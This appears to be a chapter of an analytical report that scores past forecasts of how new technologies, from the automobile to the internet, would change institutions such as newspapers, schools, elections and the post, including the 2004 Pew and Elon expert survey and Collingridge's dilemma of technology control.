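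The assessors were also far better at identifying mechanisms. For each new technology in the politics chapter, they set out what it might improve, what it might damage, and which costs, rules or owners would determine the result. They thought bulletin boards might revive or fragment public debate, and cable advertising might make politicians more accountable or more remote. An assessment that allows for both outcomes can hardly be wrong, but it gives a legislator little idea which to expect.

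Almost all the predictions with dates came from the visionaries. The assessors had little reason to offer dates, since their job was to give Congress options. Many of the visionaries had businesses to promote. Randy Adams, who predicted an endless array of online shops, was the founder of the Internet Shopping Network. Marty Tennenbaum, who predicted that 100,000 companies would sell through the internet within three years, was the head of CommerceNet, which hoped to handle their transactions.

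One forecast combined the strengths of both groups. In July 1990 Senator Al Gore wrote in *The Washington Post* that the federal government would support the network at first, and that user fees would then make it viable as a private business reaching into homes. He gave no date, but he identified who would pay at each stage and why the change would happen. Gore also sponsored the 1991 law that funded faster research networks, so he was partly describing his own plan.

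## The internet and eleven institutions: the 2004 expert survey

Book and Frontani gathered predictions from old newspapers and magazines, so the people they quoted had never answered the same question. In September 2004, the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University drew on their database of predictions from 1990 to 1995 to survey a large group of experts. They asked the experts how much the internet would change each of eleven institutions in the next ten years. None of the earlier assessments had ranked institutions in this way.

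### Who answered, and the marks they gave

For *The Future of the Internet*, Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) emailed just under 1,000 people, beginning with well-known internet figures from the database, and asked them to pass the invitation on. By 1 November, 1,286 people had answered. About 7 per cent of the email addresses had failed, so at least a quarter of the respondents must have come by referral. About half had been online before 1993. A third worked at universities and another third at companies or consultancies. Because people chose whether to take part, the results describe this group and not experts in general.

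Each respondent marked every institution from 1, for no change, to 10, for radical change.

| Institution | Mean mark | Share giving 8, 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations and publishing | 8.46 | 76% |
| Education | 7.98 | 64% |
| Workplaces | 7.84 | 60% |
| Medicine and health care | 7.63 | 57% |
| Politics and government | 7.39 | 52% |
| Music, literature, drama, film and the arts | 7.18 | 49% |
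| International relations | 6.74 | 39% |
| Military | 6.53 | 37% |
| Families | 6.24 | 30% |
| Neighbourhoods and communities | 6.16 | 27% |
| Religion | 4.69 | 12% |

Nobody defined "radical change", so we can't say whether 7.98 was the right score for education. We can ask whether education changed more than medicine or the arts, but the answer would still be a judgement, because there is no common unit for change in a school and a newspaper. One respondent rejected the survey's question, arguing that the internet does not "bring" change to institutions because institutions shape and develop it.

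### How good the ranking was

The experts were right about news. Federal figures reported by infoDOCKET (2017) show that American newspapers employed 41,400 reporters and editors in 2015, 4 per cent fewer than in 2014 and 37 per cent fewer than in 2004. About a third of these jobs had therefore gone by 2014, the survey's target year. According to the Courier-Herald, nearly 3,500 newspapers closed between 2005 and 2025, and the number of newspaper jobs of all kinds fell from 365,460 to about 91,500.

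The recession of 2007 to 2009 explains some of the fall, but not most of it. The yearly changes listed in the Tow Center's *By the Numbers* add up to a 59 per cent drop in newspaper advertising income between 2006 and 2014. Advertising income fell by 27 per cent in 2009 alone, but it kept falling by 6 to 8 per cent in almost every year of the recovery. Circulation income was about 1 per cent higher in 2014 than in 2006.

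One respondent expected newspapers to die slowly because readers would turn to news websites, chat rooms and online games. James Brancheau, a media analyst at the research firm Gartner, came closer to the cause of their decline. He expected advertising, media and commerce to merge and the profits to go to new "digital media titans" such as Google and Starbucks.

The experts probably ranked education too high by placing it second. Government statistics show that 28 per cent of American university students took at least one online course in the autumn of 2014, about twice the share ten years earlier. Schools changed much less, with fewer than one public school pupil in 200 attending a fully virtual school in 2013–14.

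The respondents had reason to expect this. When Fox and colleagues asked what had surprised them about the previous decade, many said how little education had changed. Yet the respondents had already given education the second-highest rating for expected change over the next decade. Gary Bachula, who had worked on a fast research network for universities, wrote that schools and colleges had resisted change more than he would have predicted a decade earlier. He still expected an "avalanche" once one of the older universities moved aggressively.

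Sixth place was probably too low for the arts. American revenue from recorded music fell from about $12 billion in 2004 to about $7 billion in 2014, and Blockbuster, the largest video rental chain, went bankrupt in 2010. These businesses, like newspapers, sold things that a computer could copy, so a forecaster who understood the threat to news could have applied the same reasoning to records and films.

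Medicine did change quickly in one respect, its record-keeping. About a fifth of office doctors kept electronic records in 2004, and more than four-fifths did in 2014. However, the internet was only part of the reason, because Congress passed a law in 2009 that paid doctors and hospitals more than $30 billion to adopt electronic records.

Religion, which the experts ranked last, is the hardest case to judge. In Pew's large surveys, the share of American adults who called themselves Christian fell from 78 per cent in 2007 to 71 per cent in 2014 and 62 per cent in 2023–24. That is a big change, but the experts rated only the change that the internet would cause. The computer scientist Allen Downey estimated in 2014 that internet use could account for about 20 per cent of the decline in religious affiliation since the 1980s. He inferred this from a correlation in survey answers, and people who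 were already drifting from religion may have spent more time online. If he is right, the internet did affect religion, but religion still belongs near the bottom of the ranking.

### Fourteen propositions

The experts also read fourteen statements about 2014 and could agree, disagree or challenge the wording. The scores below are for the statements, not the experts, so experts who rejected a statement that proved wrong were right.

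| Statement about 2014 | Agreed | Disagreed or challenged | Position in 2014 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A devastating attack hits the information network or power grid | 66% | 18% | Costly attacks, none clearly devastating | Too vague to score |
| Networked devices bring more surveillance and more arrests | 59% | 23% | More surveillance, arrests uncounted | Foreseen, weakly |
| Most students spend part of the school day in virtual classes | 57% | 27% | A minority at universities, few in schools | Wrong timing |
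| Telework and home-schooling blur work and leisure and alter family life | 56% | 26% | 4.5% of workers mainly at home | Wrong timing |
| Independent creative work circulates freely online and wins wide attention | 54% | 27% | YouTube had over a billion users | Foreseen |
| All media arrive by internet, and a computer replaces the television | 53% | 28% | Television kept its place and began to show streamed video | Right function but wrong technology |
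| 90% of Americans have much faster broadband at home | 52% | 28% | About 70% had broadband | Wrong timing |
| Most users can still copy digital products freely and anonymously | 50% | 33% | Possible, but many had moved to paid streaming | Foreseen, weakly |
| Extremist groups solidify and grow | 48% | 33% | Depends on the count | Foreseen, weakly |
| Civic involvement increases substantially | 42% | 42% | Volunteering had fallen | Wrong direction |
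| Online resources ease the main problems of health care | 39% | 41% | Costs had risen | Wrong direction |
| Larger social networks increase trust | 39% | 47% | Networks grew, trust did not | Wrong direction |
| People filter out opposing views, and politics polarises | 32% | 50% | Polarised, for disputed reasons | Disputed |
| Most votes are cast online, and turnout rises | 32% | 50% | Almost no online votes | Wrong direction |

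Between 15 and 20 per cent of respondents skipped each statement, so agreement among those who answered was higher than the overall figures, at about 79 per cent for the devastating attack. A statement's level of support was a poor guide to whether it came true. Of the eight statements that at least half of the respondents accepted, three had come true in some form by 2014. Of the six less popular ones, the statement on the growth of extremist groups arguably came true, and it is disputed whether the one on political polarisation did.

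Fox and colleagues combined several claims in many of the statements to provoke comment. One respondent complained that the statements usually took the form A will cause B and B will cause C, when he might accept only A and B. Coates's chain from the television set to divorce has the same problem.

Measured growth in extremism can depend heavily on what is counted. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation whose classifications many conservatives dispute, listed 762 American hate groups in 2004 and 784 in 2014, so that count barely changed. Its separate count of armed militias and other anti-government groups rose from about 150 in 2008 to more than 870 in 2014. Neither count measures membership. In his answer to the survey, the technology writer Fred Hapgood had predicted more groups but not more zealots.

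### Changes that came late

Several of the propositions were wrong only about the date, most clearly in the case of universities. The share of students taking at least one online course rose from 28 per cent in 2014 to about 37 per cent in 2019, jumped to about three-quarters in the autumn of 2020, and was still a little over half in 2022, so "most students" is now accurate for universities. Schools also went online in 2020, but nearly all returned to classrooms, with pupils still grouped mainly by age.

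Remote work followed a similar path. The Census Bureau found that 5.7 per cent of workers mainly worked at home in 2019, 17.9 per cent in 2021 and about 13 per cent in 2024. Many more now divide the week between home and office, so economists who count days instead of people estimate that more than a quarter of paid working days are worked at home. Mike O'Brien, a computer scientist quoted in Elon University's *The 2004 Survey*, had argued that people went to offices because the paper was there, and that the internet would affect cities as profoundly as the car had.

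Paper had largely gone by 2014, but workers were still in the office. Employers, managers and employees each had reasons to wait for others to change first, until the pandemic made them all switch to remote work in the same month. No respondent could have predicted that date from the technology, but one anonymous respondent thought ten years was too short for such a change and suggested "perhaps in two decades", a better forecast than most.

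Home-schooling, the other half of that proposition, grew from about 2.2 per cent of school-age children in 2003 to about 3.3 per cent in 2016. The technology broadcaster Moira Gunn had objected that anyone who linked home-schooling to telework had never stayed at home with a child. Many parents who tried to do both in 2020 probably found it difficult.

Brancheau was again more accurate than the majority about television. He thought it would still be central in ordinary households in 2014 and that the tipping point would come closer to 2020. According to the ratings company Nielsen, Americans first spent more time watching streaming services than cable in July 2022, mostly on television sets.

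### Changes that went the other way

Half the experts rejected the idea that most Americans would vote online by 2014, and they were right. Some states accept electronic ballots from soldiers and citizens abroad, but all overseas and military ballots together make up well under 1 per cent of the vote. Several respondents explained why online voting would not spread. One wrote that somebody else can hack anything that programmers can secure. Another argued that nobody can prevent coercion without a secret ballot that observers can monitor, a problem that a better network does not solve.

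Turnout in 2014 was the lowest in a midterm election since 1942. It reached about 66 per cent in 2020, the highest in more than a century. Over 40 per cent of voters that year voted by post. Easier voting may have raised turnout a little, but the election was also unusually bitter.

Estonia has tested the proposition properly. It introduced internet voting in 2005, and just over half the voters in the March 2023 parliamentary election cast their ballots online. Turnout stayed close to 64 per cent from 2011, and in 2017 the government had to suspend about 760,000 national identity cards because of a flaw in their chips. In 2004 one anonymous American had rewritten the proposition to say that security concerns would remain, most votes would go online anyway, and participation would not change. That prediction was wrong about the United States but fits Estonia quite well.

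The hopes for civic life and trust failed more plainly. Federal surveys found that 28.8 per cent of Americans volunteered in 2004 and 25.3 per cent in 2014. In the mid-2000s, about a third of Americans said that most people can be trusted, and the share was about the same in 2014 and 2024. The experts who expected much larger social networks were right (Facebook had opened in February 2004). Many of them rejected the part of the proposition about trust, because they also expected spam, fraud and rumour to spread.

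Health spending rose from about 15 per cent of the American economy in 2004 to about 17 per cent in 2014. More people had insurance by 2014, but that was because of the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Ted Eytan, who ran the website of a large medical group, had written that online technology would only codify existing health policy and that the system needed real reform, including to its finances.

### What counts as a devastating attack

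Two-thirds of the respondents expected a devastating attack, more than agreed with any other proposition, but they disagreed about what "devastating" meant. Simson Garfinkel, a writer on computer security, thought that such attacks already happened every six to twelve months, unless the word implied loss of life. Hapgood thought the network was too decentralised to go down for a whole day.

Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase*, published in October 2014, lists attacks since the 2004 survey, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the theft of data on 76 million households from the bank JPMorgan Chase. That same year, *Predictions Ten Years Later*, a post on the telecoms consultant's blog POTs and PANs, scored the prediction as wrong.

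Pew then asked a better question, which defined widespread harm as significant loss of life or losses of tens of billions of dollars. It asked whether a major attack would have done such harm to a nation's security by 2025, and 61 per cent of 1,642 respondents said yes (Lever, 2014, *'Major' hacking attack in US looms*). The nearest event is probably NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017 that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, just short of the threshold, so the prediction narrowly failed on cost. Without a definition, both those who said yes and those who said no could have claimed to be right.

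### Filtering and polarisation

Only 32 per cent of the experts agreed that most people would use the internet to filter out opposing views and that this would further polarise politics. A Pew study published the same autumn supported their doubts, finding that internet users were not shutting themselves in echo chambers.

American politics did polarise. On the 0-to-100 scale used in national election surveys, the average rating that supporters of one party gave the other fell from the high 30s in 2004 to about 20 in 2020. Researchers disagree about how much the internet contributed.

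Some evidence supports the sceptics of 2004. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet least. Andrew Guess matched survey answers to people's web browsing and reported in 2021 that most people in either party had fairly moderate and overlapping news diets, while a small group of strong partisans accounted for much of the traffic to extreme sites. If that is right, most people did not do what the proposition described.

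Other studies suggest that the internet has contributed to polarisation. In 2017, Yphtach Lelkes, Gaurav Sood and Shanto Iyengar compared American states whose laws made it cheaper or more expensive to lay cables, and concluded that wider access to broadband had increased hostility between the parties. In a 2020 study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some Facebook users to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 election. Those users' opinions on policy became less polarised, but their feelings about the other party did not clearly change.

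The largest experiments took place during the 2020 election, when Meta let outside academics alter what some users saw. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the amount of like-minded material on Facebook by about a third for more than 23,000 people over three months, and found no measurable effect on their attitudes. Critics replied that three months is short after a decade of use, and that changing one person's feed does not change the politicians, journalists and friends around that person. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered feeds on X, formerly Twitter, for ten days to show more or less material hostile to the other party, and moved people's feelings toward that party by about two points out of 100. Exposure to hostile content is a different mechanism from the filtering that the proposition described.

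The evidence therefore fits a modest effect of some online material on some people better than it fits the claim that most people sealed themselves off. The predicted outcome occurred, but its cause is uncertain. Ruff had this situation in mind when he said that nobody could trace a technology's effects. Among the 2004 respondents, Jorge Reina Schement of Penn State University gave the answer that has held up best. He thought polarisation came from differences in values and would continue with the internet's help. He was among the half who disputed the proposition, but so were people who expected political debate to improve, so the percentages do not show the most useful disagreement.

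### The 2010 survey on responsive institutions

Pew and Elon repeated the survey several times. For the fourth, run between December 2009 and January 2010, they replaced the compound propositions with pairs of opposite statements about 2020 and asked people to choose one from each pair. *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future* (Anderson and Rainie 2010) reports the answers of 895 people to the pair on institutions. Of these, 72 per cent expected online cooperation to make governments, businesses and other mainstream institutions "significantly more efficient and responsive", while 26 per cent expected institutions to deal with citizens and customers mainly as they had in the twentieth century. The 371 longtime experts in the group split almost identically, 71 to 26.

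The written answers were more cautious than the votes. Many respondents who chose change doubted it would arrive by 2020, and most thought businesses would move before governments. Susan Crawford, a law professor who had just left President Obama's National Economic Council, was less optimistic than she had been before her time in government and wrote, "Ask me again in 2020." The futurist Jamais Cascio expected institutions to adopt online tools to the extent that the tools gave them more control over the public.

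Greater efficiency did not bring greater responsiveness. Americans filed about 70 per cent of individual tax returns electronically in 2010 and more than 90 per cent in 2020, which saved the tax authority much work. But its staff answered about three-quarters of the callers who asked for a person in 2010 and only about half in 2020. The pandemic closed call centres that year, but the share had already fallen to about 65 per cent in 2019, after years of budget cuts. Federal services scored 65.4 out of 100 in 2010 and 65.1 in 2020 on the American Customer Satisfaction Index, a long-running survey. About a fifth of Americans trusted the government in Washington most of the time in both years.

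The majority was therefore right that institutions would become more efficient, at least in routine paperwork, but wrong that they would become more responsive. These measures are American, and other countries may have done better. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) note in *Predicting the Internet* that government responsiveness had risen in most countries by 2019, while most Americans still doubted that their elected officials listened.

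Vogels and colleagues also went back to some of the original respondents. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on education, had predicted in 2010 that by 2020 people would be well into replacing industrial-age institutions with new ones and would govern and educate themselves. Ten years later he was "surprised how slowly it has all happened" and put the change another ten years away. He blamed inertia more than resistance, saying people rarely change how they do things without a compelling reason and an easy way to do it. He also expected local organisations to change first and national ones last.

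Hapgood declined to choose between the two statements. He thought institutions would keep their old form but perform better. His example was a bus stop, which would still be there in 2020 but would show when the bus was actually going to arrive. Many cities had such displays by then, and passengers elsewhere could look up arrival times on their phones.

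## What the cases share and where they differ

Over the past century, institutions such as schools, elections and post offices mostly kept their form while adopting new technology, much as Hapgood's bus stop stayed where it was and gained a better timetable. Forecasters had often expected something to replace these institutions. The table compares the six cases. A shift marked "weakly" or "in part" came true only to that extent.

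| Case and date | Body | Method | Foreseen | Missed or wrong direction | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile, 1901–1979 | H. G. Wells, a British royal commission, a US presidential committee, OTA | Reasoning from travel speeds, witnesses, social surveys, projection under fixed policy | Suburbs, road taxes, traffic police (weakly) | Missed: car loans, compulsory insurance, police searches. Wrong direction: private roads, no driving test | Picturing few and prosperous drivers |
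| Television and cable, 1937 and 1971 | National Resources Committee, Sloan Commission and other cable reformers | Tracing effects from inventions, expert commission | Drama at home, political persuasion (weakly), more channels, community channels (in part) | Missed: three dominant networks, voters choosing nominees. Wrong direction: schools, political participation, leased channels, public programmes paid for by cable | Overlooking the owners in 1937, and lacking power over them in 1971 |
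| Electronic mail, 1982 | OTA | Substitution model | Postal Service loses its chance in electronic mail, privacy law (weakly) | Missed: parcels. Wrong direction: hybrid mail, fewer delivery days | Mail growth set too low and electronic rivals too early |
| Home information services, 1982 | Institute for the Future | Market forecast and a scenario for 1998 | None outright, but four functions that arrived through other technology | Wrong direction: schooling, referenda, the two-party system | Expecting public institutions to change as shops do |
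| Early internet, 1990–1995 | OTA, visionaries in the press | Study of four realms, press predictions that researchers collected later | Purchase records, unequal access, benefit cards, overlapping regulators, libraries online, targeted campaigns (weakly) | Wrong direction: advertisers' power over the news | Not seeing where advertising money would go |
| Internet and eleven institutions, 2004 | Pew and Elon University | Survey of 1,286 people | Independent creative work, and (weakly) surveillance, copying and extremist groups | Wrong direction: online voting, civic involvement, trust, health care | Too short a period, and several claims in one statement |

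In the 2004 survey the scores belong to the statements, not to the experts who judged them.

### Naming the institution, the direction and the date

Excluding the 2004 survey and the dated press forecasts, the cases give 47 scores: 14 foreseen, 6 with the right function but the wrong technology, 9 with the wrong timing, 12 with the wrong direction and 6 missed. The passages were hand-picked, so these totals are not a success rate.

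Forecasters usually named the right institution, missing only 6 of the 47 shifts. But the lists of shifts for cable, home information services and the 1990 internet study started from the documents' own forecasts, so they could not include a miss. All 6 misses were among the 24 shifts listed for the automobile, broadcast television and the post, where the lists also drew on the historical record. The true share missed is probably higher than 6 in 24, because nobody has listed every change that these technologies helped to cause.

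Forecasters had more trouble predicting direction and date. Of the 41 shifts that somebody named, they got the direction wrong for 12 and the date wrong for 9. All nine came later than expected, as did the misdated changes in the press forecasts and the 2004 survey.

The 1937 federal report shows the same pattern across all thirteen of its inventions. *Technology and Australia's Future* (Williamson, Nic Raghnaill and colleagues, 2015), a report for Australia's learned academies, describes how Steven Schnaars and colleagues rescored the 1937 predictions. About 62 per cent of the inventions took longer to reach the market than the 10 to 25 years expected. The scorers judged 38 per cent of the predicted uses correct, but only 27 per cent of the predicted social implications. With thirteen inventions, one or two different judgements would change these figures noticeably.

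Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future, which produced the 1982 videotex study, gave his name to a rule that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. The changes that came later than forecast fit the first half of the rule. The second half is harder to test because few of the forecasters looked more than twenty years ahead.

### Substitutes and single devices

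One explanation for the errors is that people think of a new technology as a replacement for an old one. The OTA's postal model counted the messages that computers would take from the post, but left out the advertising that computers would help businesses send by post. According to Williamson and colleagues, Americans in the 1830s made the opposite mistake. They saw railways as feeders for the canals and missed that railways would form a system of their own.

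This explains only part of the postal error, because the OTA also set the underlying growth of mail too low. Letters did eventually give way to electronic messages, as newspapers' classified advertisements gave way to websites. Wells also treated the car as a substitute for the horse and the suburban train, which helped him foresee the suburbs. He asked how far people would travel once they could go faster, whereas the OTA started from the amount of mail people already sent.

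A second explanation is that forecasters focus on one technology. The videotex researchers chose teletext and two-way cable, and the OTA's staff chose the wrong set of computer standards in 1990. The retrospective studies of the 1970s concluded that assessors should start from a problem rather than a particular technology. Williamson and colleagues give the example of energy, where it is reasonable to predict that someone will find a way to generate power on a large scale without carbon pollution, but not which method will succeed or when.

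However, choosing the wrong device did surprisingly little harm to forecasts about institutions. Four of the nine videotex forecasts still described the right function. A wide scope did not guarantee success either. *Critical Connections* covered the whole communication infrastructure, but its staff did not foresee that newspapers would lose their advertising. Focusing on one device explains errors about adoption better than it explains errors about schools, political parties or the press.

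### Law, money and ownership

All three misses about the automobile came from leaving out law, finance and insurance. The car also changed the law for people who did not drive. According to a book review published by Resilience, American car companies promoted the idea of "jaywalking" and persuaded cities to punish it, which moved responsibility for safety from the motorist to the pedestrian. *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the danger from cars also puts people off cycling, the kind of effect that the OTA tended to overlook. A study of only a technology's users would miss both effects.

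The royal commission is a strong counterexample. It studied law and money, yet it advised against driving tests and apparently did not recommend compulsory insurance, which became urgent only when many more people drove. The OTA likewise examined postal law and postage in detail in 1982 but got the dates wrong. An assessor can study the right laws and still go wrong by assuming the wrong number of users.

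Others blame forecasters for ignoring who will own a technology and profit from it. In a Social Science Research Council conversation with Jackson and Miller about why predictions about digital media had failed, the media scholar David Karpf thought the main reason was that people don't ask how those who already hold power will respond, or how the need to make money will distort an innovation. He said popular writing about the future leaves no room for such questions, partly because much of it promotes companies to investors.

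The best short forecasts support him. LeDuc asked what the cable companies and their regulator wanted, Baker asked what foreign governments wanted, and Gore asked who would pay for the network at each stage. But knowing the owner was not always enough to make a correct forecast. The French telephone authority controlled Minitel, but its planners misjudged how people would use it. The OTA's staff considered advertisers in 1990 but misjudged their effect on the news. Wells correctly predicted where people would live even though he was wrong about who would own the new roads.

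Ownership therefore seems to matter most when a forecast is about control or payment. It is less useful for predicting what people will do with a device once they have it.

### Politics and markets

The remaining explanation, that forecasters expected formal political institutions to change as fast as markets, fits the cases best, along with the explanation about ownership. Six of the twelve "wrong direction" scores concern public institutions or political habits that held firm: schools (twice), political participation, referenda, the two-party system and six-day postal delivery. Four more concern who would own a system, pay for it or gain power from it. The other two, the driving test and hybrid mail, fit neither group.

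Governments can move quickly, though. Britain's road fund, electronic cards for food stamps and the 1998 copyright law all came within six years of the texts that discussed them. Some commercial institutions, including bank branches and offices, changed slowly.

In both politics and markets, the fast changes were made by somebody who had the authority to make them and expected to gain, as a chancellor does from a new tax. The slow ones needed agreement from many people who were content with the existing arrangement or had won power under it. This version of the explanation fits more of the cases, but like Albright's explanation for the success of computing forecasts, it was developed after the results were known. A forecaster would have to judge in advance who would gain, and people often misjudge that.

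### Official bodies and individuals

Official bodies foresaw 11 of the 26 shifts scored for the royal commission, the 1937 report and the OTA's 1982 and 1990 studies. Wells, the cable reformers and the videotex researchers together foresaw 3 of 21. Part of this difference comes from the OTA's 1990 study, *Critical Connections*, which accounts for five of the eleven successes and mostly predicted that visible trends would continue. Without it, the official bodies foresaw 6 of 19. A few different judgements about what counts as "foreseen" could remove the remaining difference.

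Williamson and colleagues report that in Wise's larger collection, 44 per cent of experts' predictions were correct, against 34 per cent of other people's. This suggests a small advantage for experts, though Wise found it hard to say who counted as one.

The same report describes an official effort with insider access. In the early 1990s the US Army commissioned forecasts of the technologies that would matter most to ground warfare. Senior Army scientists and engineers later judged 104 of them. The forecasts divided almost evenly into those that were about right, those that expected too much progress, those that expected too little, and those that were wrong or missed the development entirely. They were forecasts of machines, which are usually easier to predict than institutions.

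Individuals made almost all the dated predictions about the internet, and some of the best undated ones. But people such as LeDuc and Baker stand out because we know what happened. Official opinions matter in a different way, because governments act on them. For years, British ministers cited the royal commission's advice against driving tests, while Wells's recommendations never forced a minister to defend a policy.

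### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for evidence can make a technology harder to control, though a government might reasonably wait if forecasts of institutional change are usually too early or wrong in direction. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control "has become costly and slow".

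The Postal Service went through both stages. In 1982 nobody knew when letters would decline, and by 2006 private firms already held the market for electronic mail.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson tested the dilemma against forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that regulators had often escaped it. Sometimes a new machine posed familiar dangers because it gave off a pollutant that scientists already understood. In nuclear power and civil aviation, the dangers were hard to calculate, but a few competent organisations could build in several layers of protection.

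Regulators had more trouble when scientists discovered a new kind of harm, as in the 1950s, when researchers traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust. Regulators also struggled when the risk depended mainly on how people, firms and governments responded to the technology. Such responses are hard to foresee, and controlling them can interfere with people's liberties.

Changes in institutions are nearly always of this last kind, so on Parson's account the dilemma should be harder to escape with the press or political parties than with air pollution. Late control is still possible. Congress, for example, began to regulate car safety when Americans already depended on cars.

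### Replies to the dilemma

Collingridge's own answer was to choose technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling write that his methods include keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding large investments that can't be recovered. He also warned that forecasts can make themselves come true. Energy planners who expected demand to grow built more power stations, consumers adjusted to the extra supply, and the planners appeared to have been right.

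This advice has limits. Large systems can be cheaper to run, and a telephone network or postal service is useful because it is large. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted affected people to take part in decisions but did not explain how to identify them beforehand. According to *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), flexibility is "not a panacea", and relying on it may distract people from thinking ahead.

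Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s and 1990s. They brought the results of an assessment into the design of the technology, so that social effects became a design criterion. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, proposed going further and putting social scientists alongside laboratory researchers from the start. Their method has four parts, which run at the same time:

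- studying how society responded to comparable technologies in the past;
- mapping who is doing what research, and where;
- following public knowledge and attitudes as they change;
- assessing possible effects with the public, partly through scenarios.

In a hypothetical example from nanotechnology, researchers want to release tiny crystals into the air to capture pollution. The assessors write a scenario of the likely effects, and members of the public discuss it with the researchers, perhaps raising worries about breathing in the crystals. Together they produce revised scenarios. The researchers may then choose different questions or applications, and the assessors record whether the outcome moved away from the original scenario.

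Guston and Sarewitz think people can make good decisions without accurate predictions. Nobody can forecast a particular hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans reduce the damage. Guston and Sarewitz favour small steps, close monitoring and correction. The early years of Minitel resembled this approach, because the French authority introduced it region by region and experts soon corrected their view of who would use it.

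Small steps did not prevent Minitel from later becoming an obstacle to the web. Guston and Sarewitz describe other practical problems. Nanotechnology research was already too large and varied for one assessment, and the public may not care about a technology that does not yet affect them. Their paper proposes pilot projects, so it offers a plausible method but no evidence that the method improves outcomes.

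Guston later worked on the broader idea of anticipatory governance, which *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2013) defines as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". This capacity depends on foresight, public engagement and the integration of social and scientific research, which Guston concedes may not be complete solutions. Aykut et al. raise a more basic concern, that expert study of the future can narrow what people think is politically possible. The British and German videotex forecasts are a mild example, because the authorities used them to persuade firms that a particular future was coming.

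Collingridge's dilemma is now a common starting point in writing on AI. According to *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, AI's risks are hard to forecast until people deploy the systems at scale, and by then regulation is difficult. The study treats the European Union's AI Act as an attempt to build anticipation into law. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) emphasises that Collingridge thought people could overcome the dilemma, and favours rules that adapt to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of it, keeping regulation flexible or trying to predict early which futures might follow. The historical cases give more support to flexible regulation, because most forecasts that named the right institution were wrong about something else a regulator would need to know.

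### Are assessments forecasts at all?

Defenders of technology assessment can object that this scoring misses the point, because assessments exist to inform choices. The OTA wrote that its postal study was not a prediction, and Guston and Sarewitz note that the office distanced itself from technology forecasting from the start. According to an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), early supporters also wanted technology assessment to strengthen democratic debate in Congress, and an accuracy score can't measure that.

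The Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) study of the polygraph, or lie detector, shows what an assessment can do without long-range prediction. In 1983 the Reagan administration and the Defense Department wanted to use the test much more widely, to investigate leaks and to screen staff with access to secrets. People who refused it could face consequences at work. That February the House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA to examine the scientific evidence.

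The Office of Technology Assessment's staff studied how examiners carried out the test, reviewed the existing research, and published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* in November 1983. They had found only four studies directly relevant to screening. None had tested the polygraph for the purposes the government proposed, and all had serious design flaws. The staff concluded that the evidence did not establish the test's validity for screening. A 1980 survey for the intelligence agencies had rated the polygraph highly for its productiveness, but a test can be productive if it frightens people into confessing, even if it can't detect a lie.

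The OTA's conclusion held up well. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie detectors, though it exempted government agencies, whose plans had prompted the OTA's study. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences also questioned the polygraph's accuracy, especially for screening job applicants. The Energy Department stopped routine screening of applicants and employees in October 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007).

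This case shows that an assessment can be valuable without a forecast, but it does not excuse the forecasts in other assessments. The polygraph was decades old, so the staff could check whether it worked, while the postal and videotex researchers were asking about things that had not happened yet. The law that created the OTA required it to identify "probable" effects, and the Congressional Research Service notes that OTA reports were meant to be a factor in legislation. Guston and Sarewitz themselves accept that every decision rests on some expectation about the future. The OTA's expectations about mail volume affected which postal policies looked sensible, so it is fair to check them.

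The defence can also be too convenient. The US Army's forecasters argued that their exercise had been useful, even where the predictions were wrong, because it helped them justify their plans and budgets to Army leaders. That benefited the forecasters, but a wrong forecast that helps to win a budget may lead to worse decisions.

The polygraph study was also atypical in its apparent influence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Restoring Congress's Brain*, it is hard to find more than a few OTA reports that clearly affected legislation. A former staff member told the magazine that the office mostly studied slow, hidden problems, which he compared to termites in the basement. Early warning is most useful for such problems, but its effect is also hardest to show.

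### What a random draw would add

The six cases were chosen rather than sampled, and their subjects are unusually alike. Five concern communication, and all deal mainly with the United States, except for part of the automobile case. Communication and information technologies was only one of nine programme areas that the Office of Technology Assessment once listed. The others included energy, health, food, biology, international security and the oceans. Hospitals, electricity companies and farm agencies may respond to new technology quite differently from newspapers and political parties.

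A random sample from the OTA's archive would include these subjects, along with forgotten reports. It would also show how often assessors made checkable forecasts about institutions. If most reports contained none, the 47 scores would come from a minority of studies whose assessors were unusually willing to make such forecasts. Parson's findings suggest that forecasts about health and pollution might be more accurate where the dangers were already familiar. But hospitals and regulators also have interests and habits, so forecasts of their responses might be no more accurate than forecasts about schools.

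The number of reports would matter more than the number of forecasts, because forecasts in the same report are not independent. The OTA's projections of postal jobs and postage failed largely because its projection of mail volume failed, so scoring all three adds little more information than scoring one. If half the forecasts in the archive were right, a random sample of 50 independent ones would usually give an estimate within about 14 percentage points of the true share. An estimate from 50 forecasts in only five reports would be much less precise.

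At least two people should score each forecast separately. Even then, the result would describe only one American office between the 1970s and 1995, not commissions in other countries or individuals.

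## AI risk registers: how they treat institutions

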